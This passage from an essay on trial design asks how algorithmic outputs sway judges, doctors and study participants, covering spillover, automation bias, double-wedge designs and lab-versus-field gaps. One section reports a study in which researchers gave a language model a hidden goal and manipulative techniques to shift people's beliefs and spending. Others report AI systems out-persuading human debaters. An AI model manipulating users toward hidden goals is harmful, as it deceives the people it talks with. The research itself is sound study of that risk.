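Hudson's solution is a zero-sum contest between two or more predictors, in which each one's score is its own accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others. A predictor no longer gains by making the outcome easier to predict, because that raises its competitors' accuracy too. If one predictor exaggerates the risk of the extra care, another can win by reporting the true figure, as long as the doctors act on the more favorable prediction. Hudson proves that when every predictor knows the true probabilities, the decision-maker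 takes the action she most prefers and gets honest predictions about it. In his experiments in a simple artificial environment, zero-sum training also removed manipulative behavior that a model had already learned.

The contest addresses the predictors' incentives but does not measure their influence, because their scores do not depend on whether the doctors would have chosen the same treatments anyway.

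## Whether earlier outputs change later decisions

Tossing a separate coin for each case measures an output's effect correctly only if one defendant's score does not affect the judge's decision about the next defendant. But there are good reasons to expect such spillover. A judge who sees scores every day may learn what raises them and start judging the same way when she has no score. She may come to trust the scores and stop checking them (automation bias), or get so many warnings that she stops paying attention (alert fatigue).

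The researchers who ran the Dane County trial assumed spillover was negligible. Their critics think such trials can badly misjudge what would happen if a court showed the output in every case.

A trial can still show that outputs influence decisions when there is spillover. The randomization test remains valid if its null hypothesis is that no output changed any decision, in its own case or a later one. But the estimated size of the effect may be wrong, and a real effect may go undetected. If the judge learns the scoring formula from cases where she sees the score and applies it in cases where she doesn't, her decisions in the two groups may look alike even though the scores have changed both.

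### Three models of responsiveness

*Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) defines a judge's responsiveness as the probability that she follows a recommendation that differs from what she would have decided alone. Earlier studies mostly treated this as a fixed trait of the judge. Raji and Liu argue that it also depends on choices the researcher makes, such as how often to show the output.

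In the "treatment exposure" model, a judge becomes more responsive as she sees outputs in a larger share of her cases. People like to decide consistently, so a judge who gets a score only occasionally may settle into a routine that doesn't use it. In the "capacity constraint" model, she becomes less responsive as she sees more alarms, because she has the time or resources to act on only a limited number. In the "low trust" model, she becomes less responsive as she sees more predictions turn out to be wrong.

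Let J be her responsiveness in the next case, b her responsiveness before she has seen any outputs, and a the strength of her reaction to what she has seen. The simplest versions of the models are

- Treatment exposure: J = b + a × (share of past cases in which she saw an output)
- Capacity constraint: J = b − a × (share of past cases in which she saw an alarm)
- Low trust: J = b − a × (share of past cases in which she saw an output that proved wrong)

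Suppose a judge deciding alone would disagree with the system in 30% of cases. In the table, *a* is 40% in every model. The table lists her long-run responsiveness, then how much showing her the output would raise her agreement with it.

| Model | Starting responsiveness | Coin toss for each case | Output in every case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment exposure | 20% | 40% (12 points) | 60% (18 points) |
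| Capacity constraint, alarms in half of outputs | 60% | 50% (15 points) | 40% (12 points) |
| Low trust, errors in a quarter of outputs | 60% | 55% (16.5 points) | 50% (15 points) |

A trial that tosses a coin for each case underestimates the effect of permanent use if exposure makes people more responsive to the outputs, and overestimates it if they get tired or lose trust. Raji and Liu also describe a more extreme exposure model in which the judge ignores the system until she sees outputs in more than a certain share of cases. If that share is 60%, she will follow none of the outputs in a coin-toss trial, which shows them in about half of cases, but all of them once the court shows every output.

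Raji and Liu acknowledge that the evidence on capacity is mixed, since overloaded people sometimes rely on a system more because they have no time to think. They also note that the low-trust model, as written, does not fit bail decisions. The judge would have to learn before her next case whether the prediction was right, but she never learns this about the people she detains.

The low-trust model also assumes that the judge counts errors as a share of all cases, including those where she saw no output. She might instead rate the system by the share of the outputs she saw that were wrong. Hiding half of the outputs at random would not change that share on average, so a coin-toss trial would correctly measure the effect of permanent use once she had seen enough outputs.

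### The argument over Dane County

Raji and Liu's main example is the Dane County trial. They object that one person decided all the cases and saw the printout in only half of them. He might have ignored it to treat everyone alike, or noticed patterns in the printouts and applied them to the cases where he didn't see one. Either way, the trial would not show how he would decide if he saw the printout every time.

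Imai and colleagues thought it reasonable to assume no spillover because they analyzed only each person's first arrest, and Ben-Michael and colleagues gave the same reason. This restriction addresses whether a printout from someone's first arrest affects the decision after his second, but not whether what the commissioner learned from other people's printouts affects later decisions.

Imai and colleagues also tested for spillover. The 1,891 cases were heard on 274 dates, and the data did not give the order of cases within a day, so they checked whether decisions on one date depended on the printouts from the previous hearing date. They repeatedly reassigned the printouts on alternate dates at random to see what chance alone would produce. The p-value was 0.71, so they found no sign of spillover.

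However, the test could reliably detect only a large effect. In simulations, its power reached about 80% when the odds of a harsher decision were 2.72 times as high after a day with a printout in every case as after a day with none. An effect of that size would, for example, raise the commissioner's rate of setting cash bail from 25% of cases after a day without printouts to about 48% after a day with one in every case. Imai and colleagues advise interpreting the result with caution.

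Raji and Liu's more basic objection is that the commissioner saw the printout in about half of his cases throughout the trial, and reassigning the printouts at random does not change that. If his responsiveness depended on his average exposure, it would have settled early, and the test could not have detected the effect. They are right that a trial with one level of exposure cannot reveal the effect of another. The test could still have detected short-lived spillover, such as fatigue after a day with many printouts, if it was strong enough.

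Another weakness of the test is that it measured how harsh the decisions were, not whether they agreed with the recommendations. If spillover made some decisions harsher and others more lenient, as the printouts themselves did, the effects would have mostly canceled out, and the test could have missed them even with many more cases. It would be worth repeating the test with agreement as the measure.

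In the simple models, permanent use could have a much larger or smaller effect on agreement than the 5.6 points found in the trial. During the trial, the commissioner followed roughly 19% of the recommendations that differed from his own view. In the exposure model, showing him twice as many printouts could at most double that figure, which would raise the effect to about 11 points. In the other two models, the effect could fall as far as zero.

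The county created a partial test when it stopped hiding the printouts in January 2020. If the exposure model is right, the commissioner should have agreed with the recommendations more often in early 2020 than in the 2019 cases where the printout was shown. This would only be a before-and-after comparison, and the 2020 period would last about ten weeks, until the pandemic disrupted the courts.

Raji and Liu used the Dane County records to simulate trials with several judges. When one simulated judge saw every output and another saw none, the measured effect on decisions was up to ten times as large for some defendants as when each saw half. The effect changed most for nonwhite women, although the data included only 154 of them, and changed little for white men. Raji and Liu programmed the judges to follow the exposure model, so the simulation shows how much such behavior could distort a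 trial but is not evidence that the commissioner behaved this way.

### When reliance grows

Wang and Baiocchi (2026) give a simple model of automation bias in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*. Suppose a doctor agrees with a system's recommendation in 60% of cases when she cannot see it. Seeing it raises agreement by 10 percentage points, and having also seen the output in the previous case raises it by another 20. She therefore agrees in 70% of cases when she sees only the current recommendation, and in 90% when she also saw the previous one.

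If a coin toss decides whether she sees the output in each case, half of the shown cases follow another shown case. Her average agreement in shown cases is then 80%, and the trial measures an effect of 20 points. But if the hospital shows her every output, she will agree in 90% of cases, 30 points more than if she had never used the system.

The trial's estimate is correct for a hospital that shows half of its outputs. If the hospital shows each output with probability p, the estimated effect will be 10 + 20p points. Setting p at 0.9 would give 28 points, close to the effect of permanent use, but the estimate would be less precise because only one case in ten would be hidden.

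If the researcher knew that only the previous case mattered, she could get the right answer from the coin-toss trial by comparing shown cases that follow a shown case with hidden cases that follow a hidden one. But people's habits probably depend on more than one case. In the full model, the probability of agreement in case t is

q₀ + β_Z Z_t + β_S S_t Z_t,

where Z_t is 1 if the doctor sees the output and 0 if she does not, and S_t measures her past exposure. S starts at zero and is updated after each case:

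S_t = ρS_{t−1} + (1 − ρ)Z_{t−1}.

The example above sets ρ at 0, so only the last case counts. If ρ is 0.9, a doctor who sees every output agrees in 70% of cases at first, 83% by her eleventh case and 89% by her thirty-first. A coin-toss trial provides little data on this increase because it contains few long runs of shown cases. The chance that any given ten cases in a row are all shown is about 1 in 1,000.

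Wang and Baiocchi care mainly about whether decisions get better, so they also calculate the effect on correct decisions. Suppose the decision is yes or no, the system is right 80% of the time, and the doctor follows it just as readily when it is wrong. A decision that agrees with the system then has an 80% chance of being right, and one that disagrees has a 20% chance. Permanent use raises agreement by 30 points, so it raises the share of correct decisions by (0.8 − 0.2) × 30 = 18 points, while the increase measured in the coin-toss trial is only 12 points.

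In their model of alert fatigue, the doctor follows the system less after seeing it make mistakes, so the coin toss overestimates the benefit of permanent use. For systems that do better than guessing, the overestimate is largest when the system is right 75% of the time. A perfect system causes no fatigue, and if a system is no better than guessing, it doesn't matter how often the doctor follows it.

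People may also learn when to trust a system, which Wang and Baiocchi call calibrated reliance. Suppose the system is right 75% of the time, and experience makes a doctor 20 percentage points more likely to agree when it is right and 20 points less likely to agree when it is wrong. Her overall agreement rises by only 10 points, but her share of correct decisions rises by 20. A researcher who measured only agreement would miss much of what the doctor learned.

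Neither Raji and Liu nor Wang and Baiocchi present field data showing which of these patterns real decision-makers follow. Wang and Baiocchi cite studies in which a system's early mistakes made people skeptical of it later. Judges in Virginia also used their risk scores less over time. It seems safe to assume that behavior often changes, but not in which direction.

### Four effects of repeated exposure

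A single number cannot describe an effect that changes with experience, so Wang and Baiocchi define four effects. Each compares two histories of exposure at the same point in time. Wang and Baiocchi define them for outcomes, such as whether a patient gets better, but a researcher can apply the same definitions to decisions or agreement. The last column uses the automation-bias example.

| Effect | Comparison at time t | Agreement |
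|---|---|---|
| Global | Outputs in every case so far, against none ever | 90% − 60% = 30 points |
| Immediate | First output now, against none ever | 70% − 60% = 10 points |
| Habituation | Outputs in every case so far, against first output now | 90% − 70% = 20 points |
| Skilling | Outputs in every case until now but none in this one, against none ever | 60% − 60% = 0 points |

The global effect is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects, and separating the two can help people fix a problem. If a tool does harm at first but later becomes helpful, doctors may need to practice with it before they use it on real patients. If the benefit fades, doctors may be relying on the tool too much or starting to ignore it, and it's impossible to tell which from outcomes alone. Wang and Baiocchi suggest interviewing the doctors. Measuring how often doctors agree with the tool would also help,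 because agreement rises if they rely on it too much and falls if they ignore it.

The two parts also help explain a change over time. Suppose a tool raises agreement by 10 points in January. In June, it raises agreement by 18 points among doctors who have used it all along, but by 13 points among doctors seeing it for the first time. Habituation accounts for 5 points of the 8-point increase. The other 3 would have happened without repeated exposure, perhaps because the mix of patients changed or the doctors gained experience of their own.

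A negative skilling effect on decision quality means that people who have used the tool decide worse without it than if they had never used it. This is often called deskilling. A positive effect means that they learned something from using the tool. Wang and Baiocchi say evidence of deskilling is still at an early stage.

Skilling also affects what the hidden cases measure in an ordinary trial. Wang and Baiocchi set it to zero in all three of their models. If the doctor instead picks up the system's habits and agrees in 65% of hidden cases that follow a shown one, her average agreement in hidden cases is 62.5%. The coin-toss trial then finds an effect of 17.5 points, even further from the 30 points that permanent use would produce.

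### The stepped double wedge

Wang and Baiocchi propose measuring all four effects by randomizing when each person starts or stops seeing outputs. In an ordinary stepped wedge trial, people start using a tool at different, randomly chosen times. The "double wedge" adds people who have the tool from the beginning and lose it at different times, along with groups who always or never have it. The table shows a version with three periods, with each doctor deciding one case per period. The percentages are the agreement rates expected in the automation-bias example.

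| Group | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | Shown (70%) | Shown (90%) | Shown (90%) |
| Start in period 2 | Hidden (60%) | Shown (70%) | Shown (90%) |
| Start in period 3 | Hidden (60%) | Hidden (60%) | Shown (70%) |
| Stop in period 2 | Shown (70%) | Hidden (60%) | Hidden (60%) |
| Stop in period 3 | Shown (70%) | Shown (90%) | Hidden (60%) |
| Never | Hidden (60%) | Hidden (60%) | Hidden (60%) |

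In period 3, the researcher finds the global effect by comparing the "always" group with the "never" group. She finds the immediate effect by comparing the doctors who start in period 3 with the "never" group, and habituation by comparing the "always" group with those new starters. She finds the skilling effect by comparing the doctors who stop in period 3 with the "never" group.

In period 2, the "always" group can include the doctors who will stop seeing outputs in period 3, because they have seen every output so far. The "never" group can include those who will start in period 3, because they have seen none.

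This design needs many decision-makers, because a trial with T periods has 2T groups. Wang and Baiocchi give a formula for the group sizes that minimize the worst-case error across the four effects. With 100 doctors and three periods, the formula assigns about 19 to the "always" group and 22 to the "never" group. Only those 41 contribute to the estimate of the global effect in period 3. If the researcher instead gave the tool to 50 doctors and not to the other 50, all 100 would contribute, and the confidence interval would be about a third narrower.

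Wang and Baiocchi also compared the double wedge with a coin toss for each case in simulations of automation bias. They measured the total error, from both bias and chance variation, in the estimated average global effect on correct decisions. When past exposure could add up to 20 points to agreement, as in the example, the double wedge had less error with more than about 175 decision-makers. That threshold rose to about 830 when exposure could add at most 10 points, and to nearly 3,700 when it could add at most 5. In a small trial, the coin toss may therefore estimate the global effect more accurately despite its bias. But it can't separate the immediate, habituation and skilling effects without further assumptions about how people change.

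### Assigning people, offices or periods

A researcher who only wants to know the effect of permanent use can assign each person to see either every output or none. This way, nobody decides a case without the output after seeing outputs in earlier cases, and the design is the most efficient way to measure the global effect. But people differ in how they decide, so the trial needs many of them. Suppose judges' unaided agreement rates have a standard deviation of 10 points. Even if the output had no effect, the difference between the two groups would have a standard deviation of 14 points with one judge in each group and 2 points with 50 in each. This design was hardly possible in Dane County.

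Raji and Liu favor randomizing at two levels, first across judges and then across cases. Economists use such trials to measure how a program's effect depends on the share of people who receive it. A court system could randomly assign each judge a rate of 25%, 50% or 75%, then show the judge the output in each case with that probability. If all the judges behaved like the doctor in the automation-bias example, the three groups would show effects of 15, 20 and 25 points. The researcher would then know that the effect depends on how often judges see outputs, and could make a reasonable guess about the effect of permanent use.

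Assigning people separately fails if they influence one another. A doctor may hear from a colleague that the system is useless, or a system that sends more patients to intensive care may leave fewer beds for other doctors' patients. Wang and Baiocchi advise assigning whole hospitals or other groups in such cases. This reduces precision because people in the same hospital tend to decide alike, so 20 hospitals with 50 doctors each provide much less information than 1,000 unrelated doctors.

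When there are only a few decision-makers, the researcher can switch the output on and off for whole periods. Suppose the doctor in the example sees ten patients a day, and a coin toss each morning decides whether she sees the outputs that day. On days when she sees them, she agrees with the output in 80% of first cases and 90% of the other nine, which is 89% overall. On the other days, she agrees in 60% of cases. The trial therefore finds an effect of 29 points, but dropping the first case of each day gives the correct 30.

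Switching works well if people adjust quickly compared with the length of the period. If reliance takes months to build, a day is far too short. If people lose skills or keep what they have learned, a period without outputs will not show how they would decide if they had never used the system. The researcher also has fewer units to randomize, since 100 days with ten cases each provide 100 coin tosses instead of 1,000. Staff can also hold back a difficult case more easily when they know that outputs will be hidden all day.

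Randomizing each case independently is still the best design for testing whether outputs influence decisions at all when there are few decision-makers. It is precise, it works with a single judge, and the randomization test is valid even if spillover occurs. A double wedge is worth the extra effort when researchers need to know why an effect changes, or whether people will cope if the system is withdrawn.

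### What existing trials have done

Wang and Baiocchi reviewed randomized trials of algorithm-assisted decisions published between January 2023 and June 2026. They found 274 trials in 246 papers. In every trial, at least some people saw the algorithm's output more than once, but only 51 trials (19%) examined whether the effect changed with repeated exposure or persisted after the outputs stopped.

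Most trials assigned people, rather than individual decisions, to conditions. Of these 189 trials, 124 kept each person in one condition and 65 switched people between conditions. Another 52 trials randomized individual decisions, six of them in blocks such as days. Eleven assigned groups of people, and only two of those used a stepped wedge. The median trial had 89 decision-makers who made 28 decisions each, so most trials were probably too small for a double wedge.

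The figure of 51 is approximate. Elicit, an AI tool, searched for the papers, screened them and extracted the data, which Wang then checked by hand. She changed Elicit's answer on repeated exposure for 36 trials. She would not have seen any papers that Elicit had wrongly screened out. Still, the count would have to be far off to change the conclusion that most trials do not address the question.

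### Systems that change during the trial

Wang and Baiocchi assume that the algorithm stays the same throughout the trial. Suppose a hospital updates its system in April. In May, doctors who have used it since January and doctors who are just starting both see outputs from the new version. Comparing the two groups is still fair, but the comparison now measures how experience mostly with the old version affects the response to the new one. If the old version made many mistakes, the experienced doctors may distrust the new version even though it no longer makes them.

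An update also makes changes over time harder to interpret. If the immediate effect is larger in May than in January, the new version may be more persuasive, or the doctors' circumstances may have changed. The average effect over the whole trial would not be the effect of either version.

The simplest solution is to freeze the system until the trial ends. If that would leave the hospital with an outdated or unsafe version, the researcher should record which version produced each output and analyze the versions separately. She could also introduce the update at randomly chosen times in different hospitals to measure the effect of the update itself.

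If the developer retrains the system on the decisions of all the doctors in the trial, one doctor's choices can change the outputs that another doctor sees, even if the two have never met. Assigning whole people or hospitals to one condition will not prevent this spillover unless each hospital has its own copy of the system.

Wang and Baiocchi note that large language models can also adapt to each user. A doctor who has used such a system for months may get different answers about the same patient than a new user would. The difference between the two doctors' decisions then reflects both what the experienced doctor has learned about the system and what the system has stored about her. To separate these effects, the researcher could clear the stored information for a randomly chosen group of the experienced doctors. They would keep their experience, but the system would answer them as it answers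 a new user.

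## Whether experiments with recruited participants predict deployment

The commissioner in Dane County was deciding whether real people had to pay to get out of jail. In many other studies of AI influence, the decision-makers answer questions online for about £12 an hour, and their decisions don't send anyone to jail or cost anyone money. Researchers usually recruit them through a study sign-up platform such as Prolific. Defenders of these experiments value being able to hold everything fixed except the system's output. Critics doubt that people with so little at stake respond to a system as a judge or a doctor would.

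### What a controlled experiment makes possible

A judge hears each case once, and usually no other judge hears it. In a controlled experiment, hundreds of people can decide the same case, and the researcher can change the AI system's output while keeping everything else the same.

The researcher can also choose cases where she knows the right answer, so she can count both kinds of mistake. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) did this with 290 people in the UK, who judged whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words. One group worked alone. Three groups got recommendations from an AI system that was right 70% of the time, and two of those also got explanations or tools for exploring other interpretations. A fifth group could explore the evidence but got no recommendation.

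Let H be the share of real themes that a person finds and F the share of absent themes that she wrongly reports. The function Z turns a proportion into the matching point on a standard bell curve. Benk and Miller calculated

d′ = Z(H) − Z(F) and c = −½ × [Z(H) + Z(F)].

d′ measures how well a person tells real themes from false ones, and the decision criterion, c, measures how much evidence the person wants before saying yes. Suppose one person finds 60% of the real themes and wrongly reports 10% of the false ones, while another finds 90% and wrongly reports 40%. If half the sets contain the theme, both people are right 75% of the time, and d′ is 1.53 for both. But c is 0.51 for the first person and −0.51 for the second, who says yes on much less evidence.

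Benk and Miller found no significant difference in accuracy between the five groups. However, the criterion was 0.19 to 0.34 lower in all three groups with recommendations than in the group working alone. The recommendations changed which mistakes people made, and a researcher who looked only at accuracy would have missed this change.

In the group that explored evidence without a recommendation, the criterion was 0.09 lower, which was not significant. Benk and Miller conclude that this kind of help preserves people's own standards of evidence. They may be right, but the difference between 0.09 and 0.19 could be due to chance. They also call the shift in the recommendation group a "hidden bias," but people working alone were reluctant to report a theme, so the recommendations moved them closer to neutral. Whether that is harmful depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. It would be a concern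 in a forensic laboratory, where saying yes too easily means accusing innocent people.

Experiments with recruited participants also let researchers test outputs that nobody should deploy. Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models, has done this for manipulation. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in the United States, the UK and India, on questions about public policy, finance and health. Participants rated a belief from 0 to 100, discussed it with Gemini 3 Pro and rated it again. They then chose whether to commit to an action and whether to put money behind it.

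The researchers gave the model a hidden goal. In one condition, they told it to use specific manipulative techniques, and in another, they left these out and told it not to deceive anyone. They found that the model could change participants' beliefs and behavior. How often it used manipulative techniques did not consistently predict whether it succeeded, so a developer cannot measure influence by reading transcripts alone.

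The researchers could not ethically expose participants to serious harm, so they kept the stakes low, which limits what such a test can show. They also found that results differed between subjects and between countries, so one of these experiments may not even predict the result of another.

### Asking for a decision before and after

Many controlled experiments ask each participant for a decision, show the output and then ask again. If the decision is a number, the researcher can calculate the weight on advice:

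weight on advice = (second answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer).

Suppose a doctor estimates a patient's chance of recovery at 40%, sees the system's estimate of 60%, and changes hers to 50%. She has moved 10 of the 20 points between the two estimates, so her weight on advice is 0.5. A weight of 0 means she kept her first estimate, and 1 means she adopted the system's.

The measure is undefined if a doctor's first answer already matches the advice, and it can exaggerate small changes if the two are close. If the advice is 60% and she moves from 58% to 62%, her weight is 4/2, or 2. Averages can also be misleading, because an average weight of 0.5 might mean that every doctor moved halfway to the advice or that half adopted it and the rest ignored it.

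A more serious problem is that people sometimes change their minds without advice. The doctor might have moved from 40% to 45% just because somebody asked her to think again. The researcher must therefore either include a comparison group that answers twice without seeing the output or choose the advice at random.

If the doctor sticks to her first answer because she has committed to it, the output will look less influential than it is in a hospital where she sees it straight away. But she may also take the second question as a hint that her first answer was wrong, and change her answer more than she otherwise would.

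Asking participants to answer before they see the output may change its effect, and a researcher can check for this by also randomizing who has to answer first. Suppose that showing the output raises final agreement with it from 60% to 80% among people who answer only once, but from 60% to 70% among those who answer first. Answering first has then halved the effect, from 20 points to 10. If the deployed system will show its output immediately, the 20-point effect is the better guide.

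### An experiment on personalized advice

In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) used a before-and-after design to study whether advice is more influential when a chatbot adapts it to the user. They recruited 240 Americans who had invested in stocks. Each participant ranked three drug companies as long-term investments, discussed them with a chatbot for up to ten minutes and ranked them again. The researchers chose real companies that people could reasonably rank in any order, and hid their names.

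A computer rotated through the six possible rankings to decide which one the chatbot would argue for, regardless of what the participant thought. For a random half of participants, the chatbot connected its arguments to their values and to circumstances such as their job, age and income. For an independently chosen random half, it matched its writing style to their personality. The facts about the companies were the same for everyone.

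Of the 120 participants whose circumstances the chatbot used, 59.2% changed their rankings, compared with 35.0% of the 120 whose circumstances it did not use. The difference is 24 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 12 to 36). Matching the participant's style had no clear effect once Rahman and colleagues allowed for the number of tests they ran.

A participant can change her ranking without moving closer to the chatbot's. The study therefore measured the distance between the two rankings, defined as the total number of places the companies would have to move to turn one into the other. Swapping the top two companies gives a distance of 2, and the largest possible distance is 4. Participants began about 2.65 places from the chatbot's ranking on average. They moved 1.48 places closer if the chatbot used their circumstances and 0.98 if it did not. These are about 56% and 37% of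 the average starting distance in each group, roughly equal to the weights on advice.

The computer assigned the chatbot's ranking without regard to the participant's own, so people who changed their minds for unrelated reasons would not, on average, have moved closer to it. The movement toward it in both groups is therefore good evidence that what the chatbot said affected the participants' rankings, even though the study had no group without a chatbot.

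The evidence about investing is weaker. Participants also rated how likely they would be to invest in each company, from 0 to 100. After the conversation, ratings of the chatbot's first choice had risen relative to its last choice by 27.6 points in the group with personalized arguments and by 27.4 points in the other group. Personalization changed how people ranked the companies but had no detectable effect on how likely they said they were to invest.

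The first answers were also part of the treatment. The chatbot received each participant's first ranking and reasons, and the screen showed the two rankings side by side throughout the conversation. Someone who asked for advice before forming a view would have had a different conversation.

### Trust and measured change

Rahman and colleagues asked participants to rate the chatbot in seven ways, including how likeable and intelligent it was, how much they trusted it and whether its ranking was right. None of the seven ratings changed detectably when the chatbot used people's circumstances. For six of them, any difference appears to have been smaller than 0.4 standard deviations, though the researchers chose that limit after collecting the data. Researchers who measured only trust would probably have concluded that personalization did nothing.

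Participants noticed some influence. When they were asked how much the chatbot had affected their decision, their ratings averaged 5.20 out of 7 with personalized arguments and 4.46 without. This is some reason to ask people directly about influence, but they can be wrong about it, as the commissioner in Dane County seems to have been about his printouts.

People's reports of following advice need the same caution. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work by Luettgau and colleagues in which people reported following an AI system's advice about health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations. But someone who says she followed advice to apply for a job might have applied without it.

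In *Tailored to you*, another Google DeepMind study, 992 people discussed relationships with a chatbot every day for five days. For some, the chatbot remembered their earlier conversations; for others, it had a summary of their survey answers; and for the rest, it had neither. The researchers concluded that repeated use did more than personalization to change how competent, useful and close the chatbot seemed. However, all three groups used a chatbot every day, so the study randomized personalization but not exposure. Part of the change could have come from answering the same questions five times. Isolating the habituation effect that Wang and Baiocchi define would have required a group that first used the chatbot on the fifth day.

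### When the output is a conversation

A risk score is the same whoever reads it, but a conversation depends partly on what the person says. If two people ask a chatbot whether to accept the same job offer, and only one mentions a sick parent, they may get opposite advice. Even the same person might get different advice if she could start again. An experiment therefore measures the effect of giving people access to a system with certain instructions, averaged over the conversations they happen to have.

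Random assignment works as well for access to a chatbot as for a score. But it doesn't justify comparing one conversation with another, because participants help decide how each conversation goes. If people who ask many questions change their minds less, asking questions may have made them harder to persuade, or they may have been more skeptical to begin with.

Researchers can make the conversations more alike. Rahman and colleagues gave the chatbot a fixed sequence of six steps, which began with its ranking and ended with a summary. They used another language model to check the transcripts, and according to that check, the chatbot had argued for the assigned ranking in every session. The fixed sequence makes the conversation less like one a person would have at home. Researchers can also show one participant's transcript to a second person who faces the same decision. If the second person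 changes her mind less, taking part in the conversation probably has an effect beyond that of reading the arguments.

It is also harder to say what should replace a chatbot's output than what should replace a score in court. When a court hides a score, the judge still has the case file and the lawyers. Someone without a chatbot might use a search engine, ask a friend or do nothing. In the manipulation experiments, the comparison group read cards that favored one side, so the results show what a conversation adds to one-sided reading. Rahman and colleagues compared a personalized chatbot with an ordinary one. Neither comparison shows how people would have decided with no help at all.

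An experiment meant to predict deployment should compare the chatbot with whatever people would otherwise use. The simplest way is to let the comparison group seek help as they normally would, and record what they do.

### Changed opinions and real donations

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments involving 6,923 participants. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal, exchanged text messages about it with an AI system or a human, and rated their agreement again. The human persuaders included world debating champions and professional canvassers. In the fourth, an AI system or a professional canvasser tried to persuade people to give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The comparison group chatted with an AI system about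 something unrelated to politics.

The researchers contacted the participants again in September 2026. The table shows the effects compared with the unrelated chat. The opinion figures come from the 2,782 people who answered both times, and the donation figures are in pence out of £1.

| Measure | AI system | Human persuaders |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion, right after the conversation | 12.9 points | 7.3 points |
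| Opinion, 5 to 10 months later | 1.9 points | 0.4 points (not significant) |
| Donation, right after the conversation | 21.3p | 6.6p |
| New donation, about 4.5 months later | No detectable effect | No detectable effect |

The donations are stronger evidence of influence on decisions than the opinions are, because people gave up real money. But the sum was small, and they had only just received it. The follow-up also matters for deployment, because an opinion that lasts an hour can change what someone buys that afternoon but not how she votes six months later.

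The size of the effect again depends on the comparison. It is 21.3 pence for a charity that would otherwise contact nobody, and 14.7 pence for one that would otherwise use canvassers.

Hackenburg and colleagues also tested why the AI systems were more persuasive. When they limited the systems to messages about as long as a human's, sent about as slowly, the advantage over debaters who had practiced against the AI disappeared. The number of factual claims in a conversation also predicted how far opinions moved, whether or not the claims were true. The limit changed the length, speed and number of claims together, so the experiment cannot fully separate their effects. It does show that researchers can study what makes a conversation persuasive by randomly restricting one feature of the system.

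A study of petitions suggests that changing people's behavior may require different methods from changing their opinions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked AI systems to persuade British adults to sign real petitions. A signature counted only if the participant went to a separate website and entered a name and email address. Conversations with the AI systems raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

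The first experiment had 15 versions of the conversation, using different AI models and instructions. The versions that increased support for the petitions most did not produce the most signatures, and the correlation between the two effects was only 0.05. With 15 versions, though, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.5 to 0.5, so a moderate relationship is still possible.

Of the eight strategies in the second experiment, giving people facts about the issue changed opinions the most but raised signing the least, by 16.2 points. A strategy that combined all the others raised signing by 23.7 points. Measuring the decision itself, even in a laboratory, is therefore safer than inferring it from an opinion.

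### What changes in deployment

A paid participant has agreed to read the output, but a doctor can close an alert and a voter can ignore a message. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) separates exposure to a message from acceptance after exposure. If a conversation changes the votes of 10% of the people who have it, but only 2% of voters would ever start one, it would change about 0.2% of votes. Even that figure holds only if the people who choose to talk to the chatbot are as easily persuaded as the participants were.

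The paper estimates that persuading a voter costs $48 to $74 with a chatbot and about $100 with traditional campaigning, but it concludes that the difficulty of reaching people may limit the effect for now. Participants in the policy experiments chatted for a median of 14 minutes, which few strangers would do unpaid.

Expertise may also matter. In the stock experiment, 52.0% of those who called themselves beginners or intermediate investors changed their rankings, compared with 38.6% of those who called themselves advanced or expert, but this difference was no longer significant after Rahman and colleagues corrected for the number of tests. The time people have to decide could make the effect larger or smaller. A doctor with a full waiting room may accept a recommendation without checking it, while an investor can wait a week and ask someone else.

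People may rely on a system less when the stakes are real. *Barriers to AI Adoption*, a field experiment by Almog (2025), offers some support for this. Almog hired 450 freelancers to categorize images, with the chance of a second job at double the pay. The workers gave an answer, saw an AI recommendation and then gave a final answer. Some knew that their evaluator would see only their accuracy, while others knew the evaluator would also see how often they had switched to the AI's answer.

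Workers switched in 30.5% of cases when their reliance on the AI was private and 26.2% when it was visible. Their accuracy also fell, from 79.1% to 76.4%, even though they knew the evaluator had instructions to judge them on expected accuracy. An anonymous survey leaves out this pressure, so it may overestimate how much people at work will follow a system.

But pressure at work can also make people follow a system more. Albright suggested that Kentucky judges followed recommendations partly because doing so protected them from blame. Researchers therefore cannot predict from the higher stakes of deployment alone whether the effect will be larger or smaller there.

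The best way to find out whether experiments with recruited participants predict deployment would be to measure the same effect in both settings. Almog comes close with a companion study that gave the same image task to participants on Prolific. These participants also used the AI's recommendations less when others could see them doing so, even though looking bad cost them no money. The effect had the same direction in both studies, but the incentives were different, so the studies do not show whether an effect measured on Prolific would be the same size in a workplace.

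No published study seems to have compared how the same outputs affect the same decisions when made by recruited participants and by professionals at work. For now, laboratory experiments are good evidence that an output can influence decisions, but poor evidence of how often it will do so in deployment.

The Dane County records would be a good place to start. Researchers could give recruited participants the written case files, randomly include or leave out the printout, and measure how much it changes agreement. They could then compare that change with the 5.6-point change for the commissioner. The participants would not hear the lawyers, so a larger effect might only mean that they had less information. Researchers could look for the cause by testing other groups, such as retired judges or participants who lose money for mistakes.

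A single match between an experiment and a trial could be due to chance, so a better test would compare results for several outputs that professionals have already seen in trials. If five kinds of printout moved recruited participants by 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30 points, and moved professionals by 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, the experiments would overstate every effect but rank the printouts correctly. A court could then use cheap experiments to choose which printout to test in a full trial. Such comparisons would also show how far to trust simulations of decisions that are too rare for any trial.

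## What a trial can say about one decision in the series

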